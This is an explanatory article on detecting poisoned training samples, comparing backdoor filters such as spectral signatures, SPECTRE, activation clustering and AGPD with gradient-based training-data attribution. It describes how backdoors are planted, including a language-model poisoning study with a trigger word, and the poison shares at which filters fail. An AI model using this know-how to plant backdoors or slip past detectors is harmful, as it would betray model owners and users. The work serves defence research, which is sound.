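# Backdoor-sample detectors compared with general training-data attribution

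## Two ways of looking for poisoned training samples

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns from poisoned training samples and shows only when a trigger is present in the input. A poisoned sample is a training sample that the attacker has altered or added to plant the behaviour. The trigger can be a coloured patch on a picture, a word in a prompt or some other property of the input that the attacker chose in advance. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, point out that accuracy on ordinary test data therefore cannot reveal a backdoor, whereas conventional data poisoning can be noticed because it lowers a model's accuracy in general.

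Two kinds of tools can search a training set for poisoned samples. Backdoor filters look for a mark that backdoors are thought to leave in the data or in the model trained on it. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training sample contributed to a chosen model output. It does not assume there is an attacker, and it has uses other than finding poisoned samples.

### What the attacker plants

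*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a backdoor attack with a small red square. The attacker pastes the square into a small fraction of the training images and changes their labels to "dog". A model trained on the resulting dataset still labels a picture of a horse "horse", but it labels the same picture "dog" when the square is added, because the square reliably indicated that label in the training set. An early demonstration, *BadNets* (2017), used traffic signs. The model misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a trigger such as a yellow square.

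The same thing works with text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens (word pieces) drawn at random from a vocabulary. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic, which took part in the study. The trained models wrote fluently until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to cause this behavior, but 100 were too few.

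Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define the poison rate as the number of poisoned training samples divided by the number of all training samples, and define a separate ratio for each class. Published rates need some care because papers divide by different totals. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, report an attack at 5%, which is 250 poisoned images divided by the 5,000 images of one label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Over the whole set, the rate is about 0.5%. Souly and colleagues count tokens. Their 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text of the smallest model and 0.00016% of that of the largest. The attack succeeded on both, so in their experiments the number of poisoned documents mattered much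 more than the rate.

The red square is a dirty-label attack, one that gives poisoned samples wrong labels, such as a horse labelled "dog". A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so its poisoned samples survive a check of the labels. Khaddaj and colleagues built one by pasting hats onto cat pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The altered pictures still showed cats and kept the label "cat", but the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Clean-label attacks can be weaker. In the same paper, at a poison rate of 1.5%, accuracy fell from about 87% on clean images to 20% on triggered images under one dirty-label attack, and to 76% under a clean-label attack.

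### What each tool is given

Tran and colleagues' filter takes the training set, a network to train on it, and an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and returns a list of samples to delete. The defender does not have to supply an example of the model misbehaving, or even know that it does.

Without such an example, the filter relies on an assumption about what poisoned samples look like. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that some assumption about the clean data or the attack is unavoidable, because without one, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a rare but innocent feature. A hat on a cat, for example, could be either. One filter may assume that poisoned samples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representations, another that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows a filter's assumption can evade the filter by violating it.

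An attribution method starts from a query, the output or test example whose causes it has to find. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) formally define the task as ranking training samples by their responsibility for an undesirable output, given that output and the input that led to it. A sample's contribution can also be negative, since some samples push the model away from the output (*Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, 2026). Most of these scores are based on a counterfactual, namely how much the output would change if the sample had been missing from the training set.

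For a backdoor, the natural query is a triggered input paired with the attacker's chosen output, such as the horse with the red square and the answer "dog". Writing that query requires an input containing the trigger and knowledge of the output the attacker wanted. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, observe that once the target of an attack is known, finding the malicious samples "reduces to influence estimation". Defenders often don't have this information. In the threat model of *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), for example, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class.

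This makes many raw comparisons unfair. Suppose that on one poisoned dataset, an attribution method puts 95% of the poison at the top of its ranking and a filter catches 60%. The attribution method was given an example of the backdoor as its query, while the filter had to find an unknown trigger in an unknown class or flag poison without identifying the trigger. The 35-point gap reflects both the value of the query and the quality of the method, and we can't separate the two effects from these scores alone.

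The filter can also have the advantage. It may receive a bound on the amount of poison, and if the test attack fits the filter's assumption, that assumption gives it a good deal of information too. One run of a filter also covers the whole dataset, including backdoors that nobody has yet seen triggered, while a ranking made for one query may be useless for a second backdoor with a different trigger and target.

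Some methods fall between the two kinds. Khaddaj and colleagues use attribution scores to look for a group of training samples that strongly support one another, which doesn't require a bad output to start from. Hammoudeh and Lowd use attribution to look for the query itself, by picking out test inputs on which unusually many training samples have a very strong influence. Such methods can be compared more fairly with filters.

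When researchers run backdoor filters and attribution methods on the same poisoned samples, which find more, and how much of the difference comes from what each was given? What can we learn from success at finding planted samples about finding the training data behind a capability that nobody planted?

### Why the samples have to be planted

To score a search method, an experimenter must know which training samples caused the behaviour. Li and colleagues note that this isn't known for real-world corpora, so they mix a small set of samples designed to cause a specific behaviour into a large clean dataset. They count a method as successful if it ranks the planted samples first.

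Researchers who plant these samples can also check whether the samples together cause the attacker's output. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with and without the poison. The trigger produced the attacker's output more than 99% of the time in all three poisoned models and never in the clean ones.

When a model learns a behaviour from ordinary data, there is no list of the responsible training samples against which to check an attribution tool's results. Khaddaj and colleagues show, for example, that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the training set. A great many training images probably contributed to this behaviour, each to some degree.

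A list of planted samples shows which samples the attacker altered, but not how much each one mattered. If 300 poisoned samples would have had the same effect as 500, scoring a method against the list still treats all 500 as equally correct answers.

### How the scores work

If 500 of the 50,000 samples in a training set are poisoned, the poison rate is 1%. Suppose a filter removes 750 samples, of which 450 are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the filter removed, 450 out of 500, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed samples that were poisoned, 450 out of 750, or 60%. The filter also removed 300 clean samples and left 50 poisoned ones in the training set.

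The figure of 750 follows a rule used by Tran and colleagues, who delete 1.5 times the upper bound on the number of poisoned samples. But they apply the rule inside every class, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. With ten classes, this would delete 7,500 samples, and at the same recall, precision would be 6% instead of the 60% possible when the experimenter gives the filter the target class.

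Precision and recall depend on where the ranking is cut off, while AUROC and AUPRC summarise the whole ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random poisoned sample ranks above a random clean one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking at any poison rate. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each cutoff, and it is 1 for a perfect ranking.

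A random ranking's AUPRC depends on the poison rate. If the 50,000 samples, 500 of them poisoned, are ranked at random, the first 1,000 will contain about 10 poisoned samples and the first 10,000 about 100. Precision stays near 0.01 throughout while recall climbs from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve is about 0.01. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the general formula for this baseline, which is the number of positives divided by the total number of samples. An AUPRC of 0.05 is therefore five times chance in this example but equal to chance on a dataset with 5% poison, so scores from experiments with different poison rates are not directly comparable.

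The two measures can differ sharply. A ranking of the same data could place 500 clean samples first, then all 500 poisoned ones, then the remaining clean ones. Each poisoned sample would outrank 49,000 of the 49,500 clean ones, so AUROC would be 0.99. But AUPRC would be only about 0.31, and an investigator who read the first 500 entries would find no poisoned samples.

Hammoudeh and Lowd use AUPRC for this kind of search because poison is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject that as a general argument in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that AUROC weights all ranking mistakes equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top, and they conclude that the choice should depend on how the ranking will be used, not on how rare the positives are. AUPRC is still sensible for someone who will read or delete only the top of the list.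 It is less suitable for a defender who must catch the last few poisoned samples, because those sit low in the ranking, where AUPRC gives corrections the least weight.

A removal test measures the practical effect of filtering. The experimenter deletes the flagged samples, retrains the model and again measures the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In one test by Tran and colleagues, with 250 poisoned images and "bird" as the target label, the attack succeeded on 74.2% of triggered images. Their filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but after retraining the success rate fell to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without any poisoned images. The filter's 77% recall was enough because too little poison remained for the model to learn the backdoor.

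A detector can also do well on a removal test despite many false positives. Khaddaj and colleagues usually delete the top-scoring 10% of CIFAR-10, which is 5,000 images. If an attack poisons 1.5% of the set, only 750 images are poisoned, so precision cannot exceed 15%. In one such case, accuracy on clean images fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. A defender who wants a safe model may accept that loss, but an investigator who wants to know which samples caused the behaviour would get a list in which at least 85% of the images are clean.

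## How filters built for backdoors work

The filters in this section all start from a model trained on the suspect data, including any poisoned samples. They measure how that model handles each training sample and flag the samples with unusual values. The earliest filters examined the model's representations, the vectors of internal activations it computes for its inputs. Later filters examined the training loss, gradients and the whole course of training. The original results show that each of these signs of poisoning appears under some attacks. For filters published before 2025, those results are out of date because newer attacks avoid several of the signs.

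### Spectral signatures

The spectral-signature filter, which Tran and colleagues published in 2018, is based on a guess about how a classifier learns a trigger. In the red-square example, the square predicts the label "dog" more reliably than fur or ears do, so training should strengthen any internal feature that responds to it. The triggered horses labelled "dog" should then be separated from the real dogs in the network's representations, even if the two groups overlap in raw pixels. Tran and colleagues found this pattern, as their method worked on many of the network's later layers but failed on the raw images.

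The filter processes one class at a time, grouping samples by their training-set labels, even when those labels are wrong. Suppose a class has n samples with representations r₁ to rₙ.

1. Compute their mean, r̄, and subtract it from each representation.
2. Find v, the direction along which the centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred representations as its rows.
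3. Score each sample by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
4. Delete the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

None of these steps refers to a trigger. The filter finds poison only if the gap between poisoned and clean samples is the main source of variation in the class. Tran and colleagues measured this for images labelled "cat" using the three largest singular values, which reflect how much the representations vary along the three leading directions. In the clean class, the values were 1,017, 892 and 878. After they added images of cars with a trigger and the label "cat", the values were 1,884, 1,031 and 914. The poison seems to have created a new leading direction and moved the old ones down one place.

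Their main CIFAR-10 results cover eight attacks, each run with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. With 500, the filter missed at most 7 in any attack. With 250, it missed none in four attacks, and it missed the most, 57, in the "bird" attack described earlier. The filter also removed every poisoned image when the researchers created a more varied class, "pets", by merging cats and dogs, and poisoned it with cars.

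### How much poison the filter needs

A short calculation shows when the poison dominates. Let e be the poisoned share of a class, and D the distance between the mean of its clean representations and the mean of its poisoned ones. The mean of the whole class lies on the line joining those two points, at a distance eD from the clean mean and (1 − e)D from the poisoned mean. The gap between the groups therefore adds this much variance along the line:

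(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D²

It comes on top of the variance that each group already has in that direction.

Suppose D = 4 and clean samples have a variance of 0.04 along the line but 1 in some other direction, perhaps one that distinguishes close-ups from distant views. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 16 = 1.44 to the variance along the line, for a total of 1.48. That exceeds 1, so v points along the line. A typical poisoned sample scores 3.6², or about 13, and a typical clean one scores about 0.2.

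If only 1% of the class is poisoned, the gap adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 16 = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. Now v points along the other direction, where poisoned and clean samples look alike, so the filter deletes whichever samples are extreme there, and nearly all of those will be clean. This happens even though the poisoned samples are still 20 clean standard deviations from the clean ones along the line.

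Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the groups if D² is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With σ² = 1, D must be at least 7.7 at 10% poison and 24.5 at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example with D = 4 works at 10% poison without meeting it. The dependence on e matters most because a tenfold cut in poison raises the required distance about threefold.

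*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with one coloured pixel as the trigger. The researchers added poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in the target class and ran the spectral-signature filter. With 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 471; with 250, it removed 103; and with 125, it removed none. In the last case it deleted only clean images, and the attack success rate after retraining rose from 63% to 83%.

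Too much poison also makes detection harder. At e = 0.5, the class mean lies midway between the groups, so a typical poisoned sample and a typical clean one are both D/2 away from it and get the same score. This may explain a result in Tamang (2026), *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, where the spectral scores had an AUROC of 0.545, close to chance, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered inputs. Tamang poisoned 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set and gave all the poisoned images one target label. That class started with 10% of the images, so half of it was now poisoned.

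Tamang says the collapse is unexplained. The scoring method accounts for only part of it. Tamang replaces each score with its rank within its class, so even a filter that ranked every poisoned image above every clean one in the target class would have reached an AUROC of only about 0.78. The position of the mean is a plausible cause of the rest, though nobody has tested this. If that explanation is right, a spectral filter works only when there is enough poison to dominate the variation in a class, but the poison makes up clearly less than half of the class.

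### Whitening and SPECTRE

In the 1% example, the filter missed the poison because clean samples varied more in another direction. Whitening prevents this by rescaling the data so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Their standard deviation along the line joining the two means was 0.2, so whitening stretches the data along that line by a factor of five, and D grows from 4 to 20. The same 1% of poison now adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 400 = 3.96 to the variance along the line, well above the variance of 1 in every other direction.

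The defender doesn't know which samples are clean and so can't measure their variance directly. If the defender whitens the data using the variance of the whole class instead, a search for the direction of greatest variance finds the poison only by chance. The variance along the line, poison included, is 0.20, and rescaling by that figure makes it exactly 1, the same as in every other direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), a follow-up to SPECTRE, makes this argument in general form.

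SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimation, a family of statistical methods whose estimates stay close to the clean values even when a small share of the samples is bad. The theory behind its estimator assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution, and the number of samples it requires grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The representations in Hayase and colleagues' experiments had 4,096 dimensions, with only about 5,000 samples per class. They first project each class onto a much smaller number of leading directions, k. Then they estimate the clean mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ robustly and whiten each reduced representation h:

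h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

The last step is a score for each whitened sample. According to Hayase and colleagues, a strong attack, with plenty of poison and few different triggers, leaves a trace in many directions, while a weak one, with little poison divided among several triggers, leaves a trace in only a few. SPECTRE's score adapts to both:

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

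Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, poison included, I is the identity matrix, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and exp is the matrix exponential. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions where variance is still high after whitening. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the sample's squared length divided by k. As α goes to infinity, only the top direction counts, as in the original spectral filter. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 throughout. They also use the average score to choose k and to guess which class the attacker targeted. The guess was correct in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

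SPECTRE removed 249 of the 250 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack. After retraining, the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 88% after the ordinary spectral filter. Hayase and colleagues also tested how much the whitening contributed. With 125 poisoned images, filtering by the scores caught none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

The 51 is more than chance would give. This is compatible with the argument against ordinary whitening, which applies only to a score that uses just the top direction. A sample can lie far from the centre even when no direction has unusual variance. In the 1% example, ordinary whitening leaves each poisoned sample about 9 units from the centre along the line, while a typical clean sample is within 1. A score that includes every direction can pick up some of that distance, which probably explains the 51.

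SPECTRE did not catch every backdoor, even in its own paper. Most of the tests used images of trucks labelled "deer". In an appendix, Hayase and colleagues tried other pairs of classes, with three different trigger pixels spread over the poisoned images. When they labelled 125 poisoned dog images as cats, SPECTRE removed only one, and the backdoor still worked after retraining. They suspect that in cases like this the network merges poisoned and clean representations before the layer they examined, which would leave no separation for whitening to enlarge.

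### Activation clustering

The network gives a triggered horse and a real dog the same label for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer, the final set of activations before the output. Their filter records those activations for every training sample and handles each class separately. It reduces the activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components in the data. It then runs k-means with k = 2. This algorithm looks for two centres, m₁ and m₂, and assigns each point aᵢ to the nearer one so as to make the total squared distance small:

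Σᵢ min(‖aᵢ − m₁‖², ‖aᵢ − m₂‖²)

K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The one that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the clusters. In their experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A defender who expects at most a certain share of poison can flag any cluster that makes up a smaller share of its class.

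Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, it takes the average distance to points in the other cluster, subtracts the average distance to other points in the same cluster, and divides by the larger of the two distances. The average over all points is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.13, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09. No threshold therefore perfectly separated clean from poisoned classes.

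The most reliable test in their experiments also required the most computation. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model without it and uses that model to classify the removed samples. The new model should classify most real dogs as dogs, but it should classify horses with a red square as horses because it never learned to associate the square with dogs. The defender treats the cluster as poison if the new model assigns more of the samples to some other class than to the class they were labeled with.

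The first results were close to perfect. With 10% of each class poisoned in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering was also 100% accurate on traffic signs and on film reviews in which a made-up signature, "travelerthehorse", was the trigger.

In all these tests, poison made up 10% to 33% of the target class, and the variance calculation suggests that k-means may not isolate a much smaller share. Splitting off the poisoned group reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by e(1 − e)D², the same quantity as before. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean points with a variance of 1 in half reduces it by about 0.64. With D = 4, isolating the poison reduces it by 1.44 when 10% of the class is poisoned but by only 0.16 when 1% is, so at 1% k-means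 achieves a larger reduction by cutting the clean data in half.

Experiments by Hayase and colleagues fit this account. Their version of activation clustering used knowledge no defender would have, namely which of its two clusters contained the higher share of poison. On the one-pixel attack, it still found only 54 of 250 poisoned images in one case and 11 of 125 in another.

The size test can also miss poison that makes up a large share of the class. Tamang's version flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. It caught 99.5% of the poison on chest X-rays with 28% of the target class poisoned, but flagged no images on CIFAR-10 with half of the class poisoned. The size rule may have discarded a perfect k-means split on CIFAR-10, but Tamang did not inspect the clusters. The rule also raised false alarms, flagging about 3% of the images in two of five training runs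 on clean CIFAR-10 data.

### Samples that the model learns too early

The remaining filters use signals other than a sample's position in the representation space. One group relies on how training proceeds. A training sample's loss measures how far the model's current prediction is from the label, and it falls as the model learns. Because a trigger is a simple and consistent cue, the loss should fall sooner on poisoned samples than on ordinary ones.

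*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tracked the training loss under nine attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In six, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training set). The loss fell faster for stronger attacks, which creates a dilemma for the attacker, because a trigger that the model learns easily makes the backdoor reliable but also makes the poisoned images easier to detect.

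Simply picking out low-loss samples is harder than these averages suggest. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low one. Li, Koren and colleagues therefore change the training objective so that the difference lasts. If ℓ is the ordinary loss of a sample, the model instead minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

While a sample's loss ℓ is above 0.5, training proceeds as usual. Once ℓ falls below 0.5, its sign in the training objective flips, and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean samples hovers around this threshold, but the loss on poisoned samples falls so fast that it drops below it anyway. After 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.

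The modified objective increased the share of isolated images that were poisoned. Under a BadNets attack on 10% of CIFAR-10, the share was 26% with the ordinary loss and 100% with the modified one. On a subset of ImageNet, it rose from 21% to 100%.

The method's precision is excellent, but its recall is low. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and the attack poisoned 5,000, so the method isolated a tenth of them. When the researchers deleted those 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. Their full defence instead trains further on the whole dataset, then trains the model to get the isolated images wrong, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3%, and the average over ten attacks from 98% to 8%. Those figures measure how well the model forgets the backdoor, not how much of the poison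 the filter finds. An investigator would get a short list of poisoned images, which might be enough to recognise the trigger, but most of the poison would remain in the data.

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) also uses the training process but examines how samples affect one another. Two groups of data are incompatible if training on one does not help the model with the other. For example, training on triggered horses labelled "dog" helps a model give that label to other triggered horses but not to real dogs, and training on real dogs doesn't help it label a horse "dog".

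The algorithm for finding such groups is inverse self-paced learning. Ordinary self-paced learning starts with samples on which the partly trained model has a low loss and gradually adds harder ones. The inverse version discards progressively easier samples to look for a subset in which training on some members helps with the rest. The labels matter, even though some may be wrong, because they define what counts as helping. That suggests a weakness against clean-label attacks, since training on other cats should help the model with a picture of a cat wearing a hat that is correctly labelled "cat".

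### Gradients and training trajectories

A network has to give poisoned and clean samples of the target class the same label, so it may map them to nearly the same place in its representation space. Filters that rely on the two groups being separated there would then fail. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, use gradients instead. For a sample x with label y, they take the derivative of the model's score for y with respect to the activations in one layer, averaged over all positions in the image. The resulting vector, g(x), shows which changes in the activations would raise that score. They expected horse images that contain the trigger and are labelled "dog" to have gradients that point in a different direction from those of real dog images, even when the activations are close together.

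The method, AGPD, first identifies the target class. It requires at least one clean sample from each class as a reference, x₀. Within each class, it finds the training sample x* whose gradient makes the largest angle with that of the reference. For every sample, it then computes two cosines: c₀, between the sample's gradient and that of x₀, and c*, between the sample's gradient and that of x*. The spread of the class is

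ρ = √(average of (c₀ − c*)²)

ρ is near 0 when all the gradients in a class point the same way, because both cosines are then close to 1, and large when the gradients form two opposed groups. AGPD flags a class when its ρ exceeds the median over all classes by more than about 7.4 robust standard deviations, a measure of spread that a few extreme classes can't distort. This comparison fails if the attacker targets every class, because there are no ordinary classes to compare against. Yuan and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.3 in that case.

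Within a flagged class, the filter measures how close each sample is to the clean reference:

s = (1 − c*) / ((1 − c*) + (1 − c₀))

Suppose a clean dog has c₀ = 0.9 and c* = −0.5. Its score is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.1), or 0.94. A triggered horse with c₀ = −0.4 and c* = 0.98 scores 0.02 / (0.02 + 1.4), or 0.014. The filter removes samples that score below 0.05, finds a new x* among those left, and repeats until the class is empty. It then returns to a round where the score distribution had settled and treats only the samples removed up to that point as poison.

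Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD with ten clean reference images per class. Averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, it found 96.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Over eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 99.9% and 0.14%. With only one clean image per class, it still found more than 90% of the poisoned images under many of the attacks.

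Their comparisons with older filters use dirty-label attacks that poison 10% of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, with a single target label, that again makes half of the target class poisoned. At that share, spectral scores should no longer separate poisoned images from clean ones, and a cluster-size test can't distinguish the two groups because they are the same size. A poor result for the 2018 filters in this setting therefore doesn't show that they would fail with less poison. AGPD also has a limit, because a faint trigger blended into images that already belong to the target class makes the gradients point in more similar directions.

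Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, present TellTale, a filter that requires no clean data. It examines a sample's training trajectory, which is how the model's treatment of that sample changes during training. While Anti-Backdoor Learning uses how fast the loss drops early in training, TellTale analyses the trajectory in the spectrum domain, where a sequence appears as a mixture of slow and fast changes. This is unrelated to spectral signatures, which concern variation between samples rather than over time. According to Gao, Peng and colleagues, poisoned and clean samples differ in the spectrum in ways that are not visible in the original trajectories.

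They tested TellTale on images, audio and text, and on regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. The tests included partial backdoors, in which the trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. Across all evaluations, TellTale found at least 95.52% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones. They report in their conference slides that it works at poison rates as low as 0.05%.

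When so few samples are poisoned, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged samples are clean. For example, if 0.05% of a 50,000-sample dataset is poisoned, that is 25 samples. At its worst reported detection and false-alarm rates, TellTale would catch about 24 of them and also flag about 305 clean samples, so only about 7% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

### The filters side by side

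The last column of the table follows from how each filter works, and for some filters it has not been tested directly.

| Filter | Mark sought | Data and knowledge needed | When the mark should be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | A group of samples that dominates the variation within one class | Class labels, representations, an upper bound on the amount of poison | The poison is a very small share of the class or about half of it |
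| SPECTRE | A group that stands out after robust whitening | As above, plus enough samples per class to estimate the clean covariance | The network merges poisoned and clean representations, or poison makes up too much of the class for robust estimation |
| Activation clustering | Two distinct clusters within one class | Class labels, last-layer activations, and either a limit on the poison share, a silhouette threshold or a second training run | The poison is a very small share of the class or, for the size test, about half of it |
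| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Loss that falls unusually early | Control over training, a choice of how many samples to isolate | The model learns the trigger slowly |
| Inverse self-paced learning | Groups that do not help the model learn one another | Class labels, control over training | Clean data also teaches the model the labels on the poisoned samples, as clean-label attacks may allow |
| AGPD | Gradients within one class that point in different directions | Class labels, gradients, at least one clean sample per class | Poisoned samples closely resemble clean samples of the target class |
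| TellTale | An unusual spectrum in a sample's training trajectory | A record of each sample during training, no clean data | Poisoned and clean samples follow similar trajectories |

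## How attribution scores a sample, and why gradient scores can miss backdoors

The natural standard for attribution scores is leave-one-out retraining, in which the experimenter deletes one training sample, trains the model again and measures how the output changes. Let zᵢ be the deleted sample, q the query, θ the parameters of the trained model and θ₋ᵢ the parameters after training without zᵢ. The loss L(q; θ) is small when the model is confident in the output under investigation. The leave-one-out score is

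L(q; θ₋ᵢ) − L(q; θ)

When the query is the horse with the red square, a positive score means the model is less confident in "dog" without the sample, so the sample supported the attack.

With 50,000 training samples, this takes 50,000 extra training runs. In practice it takes more, because two runs on identical data with different random seeds give slightly different models, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one sample.

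Leave-one-out scores can also miss poisoned samples even when computed exactly. Suppose an attacker plants 150 poisoned images when 100 would have been enough. Deleting any one of them leaves 149, so the backdoor still works and the deleted image's exact score is close to zero. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes poisoning as a group effect for this reason. An attack needs a critical mass of samples, and each one's contribution is small and hard to measure. Adding up the individual scores, which *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes as the usual way to score a group, doesn't help. The sum of 150 scores near zero can still be small, even though deleting all 150 images would remove the backdoor.

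### Estimates based on gradients

Most practical methods use gradients instead of retraining. The gradient g(z) of the loss on a sample z has one entry per model parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. Training moves the parameters against the gradient to lower the loss.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, replace the deletion of a sample with a tiny change in its weight. Training minimises the average loss over all n samples. If zᵢ counts slightly less in that average, the minimum moves, and the distance depends on how sharply the average loss curves. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Deleting zᵢ lowers its weight by 1/n, which shifts the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹g(zᵢ). The dot product of this shift with the query's gradient gives the estimated change in the query's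 loss:

IF(zᵢ, q) = (1/n) g(q) · H⁻¹g(zᵢ)

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, so that it has only one minimum, and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally violate both assumptions. The Hessian also has 10¹² entries for a model with a million parameters, so practical versions approximate the product with H⁻¹ without writing out the matrix. Even that can take too long. Shan and colleagues tried it on a model trained on ImageNet and gave up after 15 days on four GPUs.

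The representer-point method is much cheaper because it treats everything before the model's final layer as fixed. Let f(z) be the representation that enters the final layer, a the model's raw score for the label of zᵢ, and λ the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Then

RP(zᵢ, q) = −(1/2λn) · ∂L(zᵢ)/∂a · (f(zᵢ) · f(q))

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative ∂L/∂a equals p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to the sample's label. The score is therefore proportional to the similarity of the two representations multiplied by 1 − p.

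TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the course of training. A training step on zᵢ with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg(zᵢ), and this lowers the query's loss by about η g(zᵢ) · g(q). TracIn adds up these reductions over every step t whose batch of b samples included zᵢ:

TracIn(zᵢ, q) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) g(zᵢ; θₜ₋₁) · g(q; θₜ₋₁)

A variant, TracInCP, computes the same product for all training samples at a fixed set of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Hammoudeh and Lowd call TracIn and TracInCP dynamic estimators because they use information from throughout training. They call influence functions and representer points static because these methods use only the final model.

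These methods can disagree even without approximation error, because they measure different effects. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to calculate these effects accurately. One ranking was based on the effect of slightly reweighting a sample and then finding the new minimum, as influence functions do. It was almost uncorrelated with a ranking based on the effect of a single training step, the quantity that TracIn adds up.

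### Versions for large models

Influence functions in their original form are intractable for large language models, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Methods that need less computation leave out the Hessian, simplify its inverse or compress the gradients.

LESS leaves out the Hessian. Xia and colleagues developed it in 2024 to select fine-tuning data that resembles a small set of examples of the desired task. Its score is a sum of cosines:

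LESS(zᵢ, q) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(g(q; θₜ), Γ(zᵢ; θₜ))

Here Γ is the sample's gradient after rescaling by Adam, a common training algorithm. To save memory, LESS uses only the gradients of LoRA adapters, small sets of parameters added to a frozen model for fine-tuning, and compresses these gradients by random projection. The cosine keeps the size of the gradient, which varies with answer length, from dominating the ranking, as Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*.

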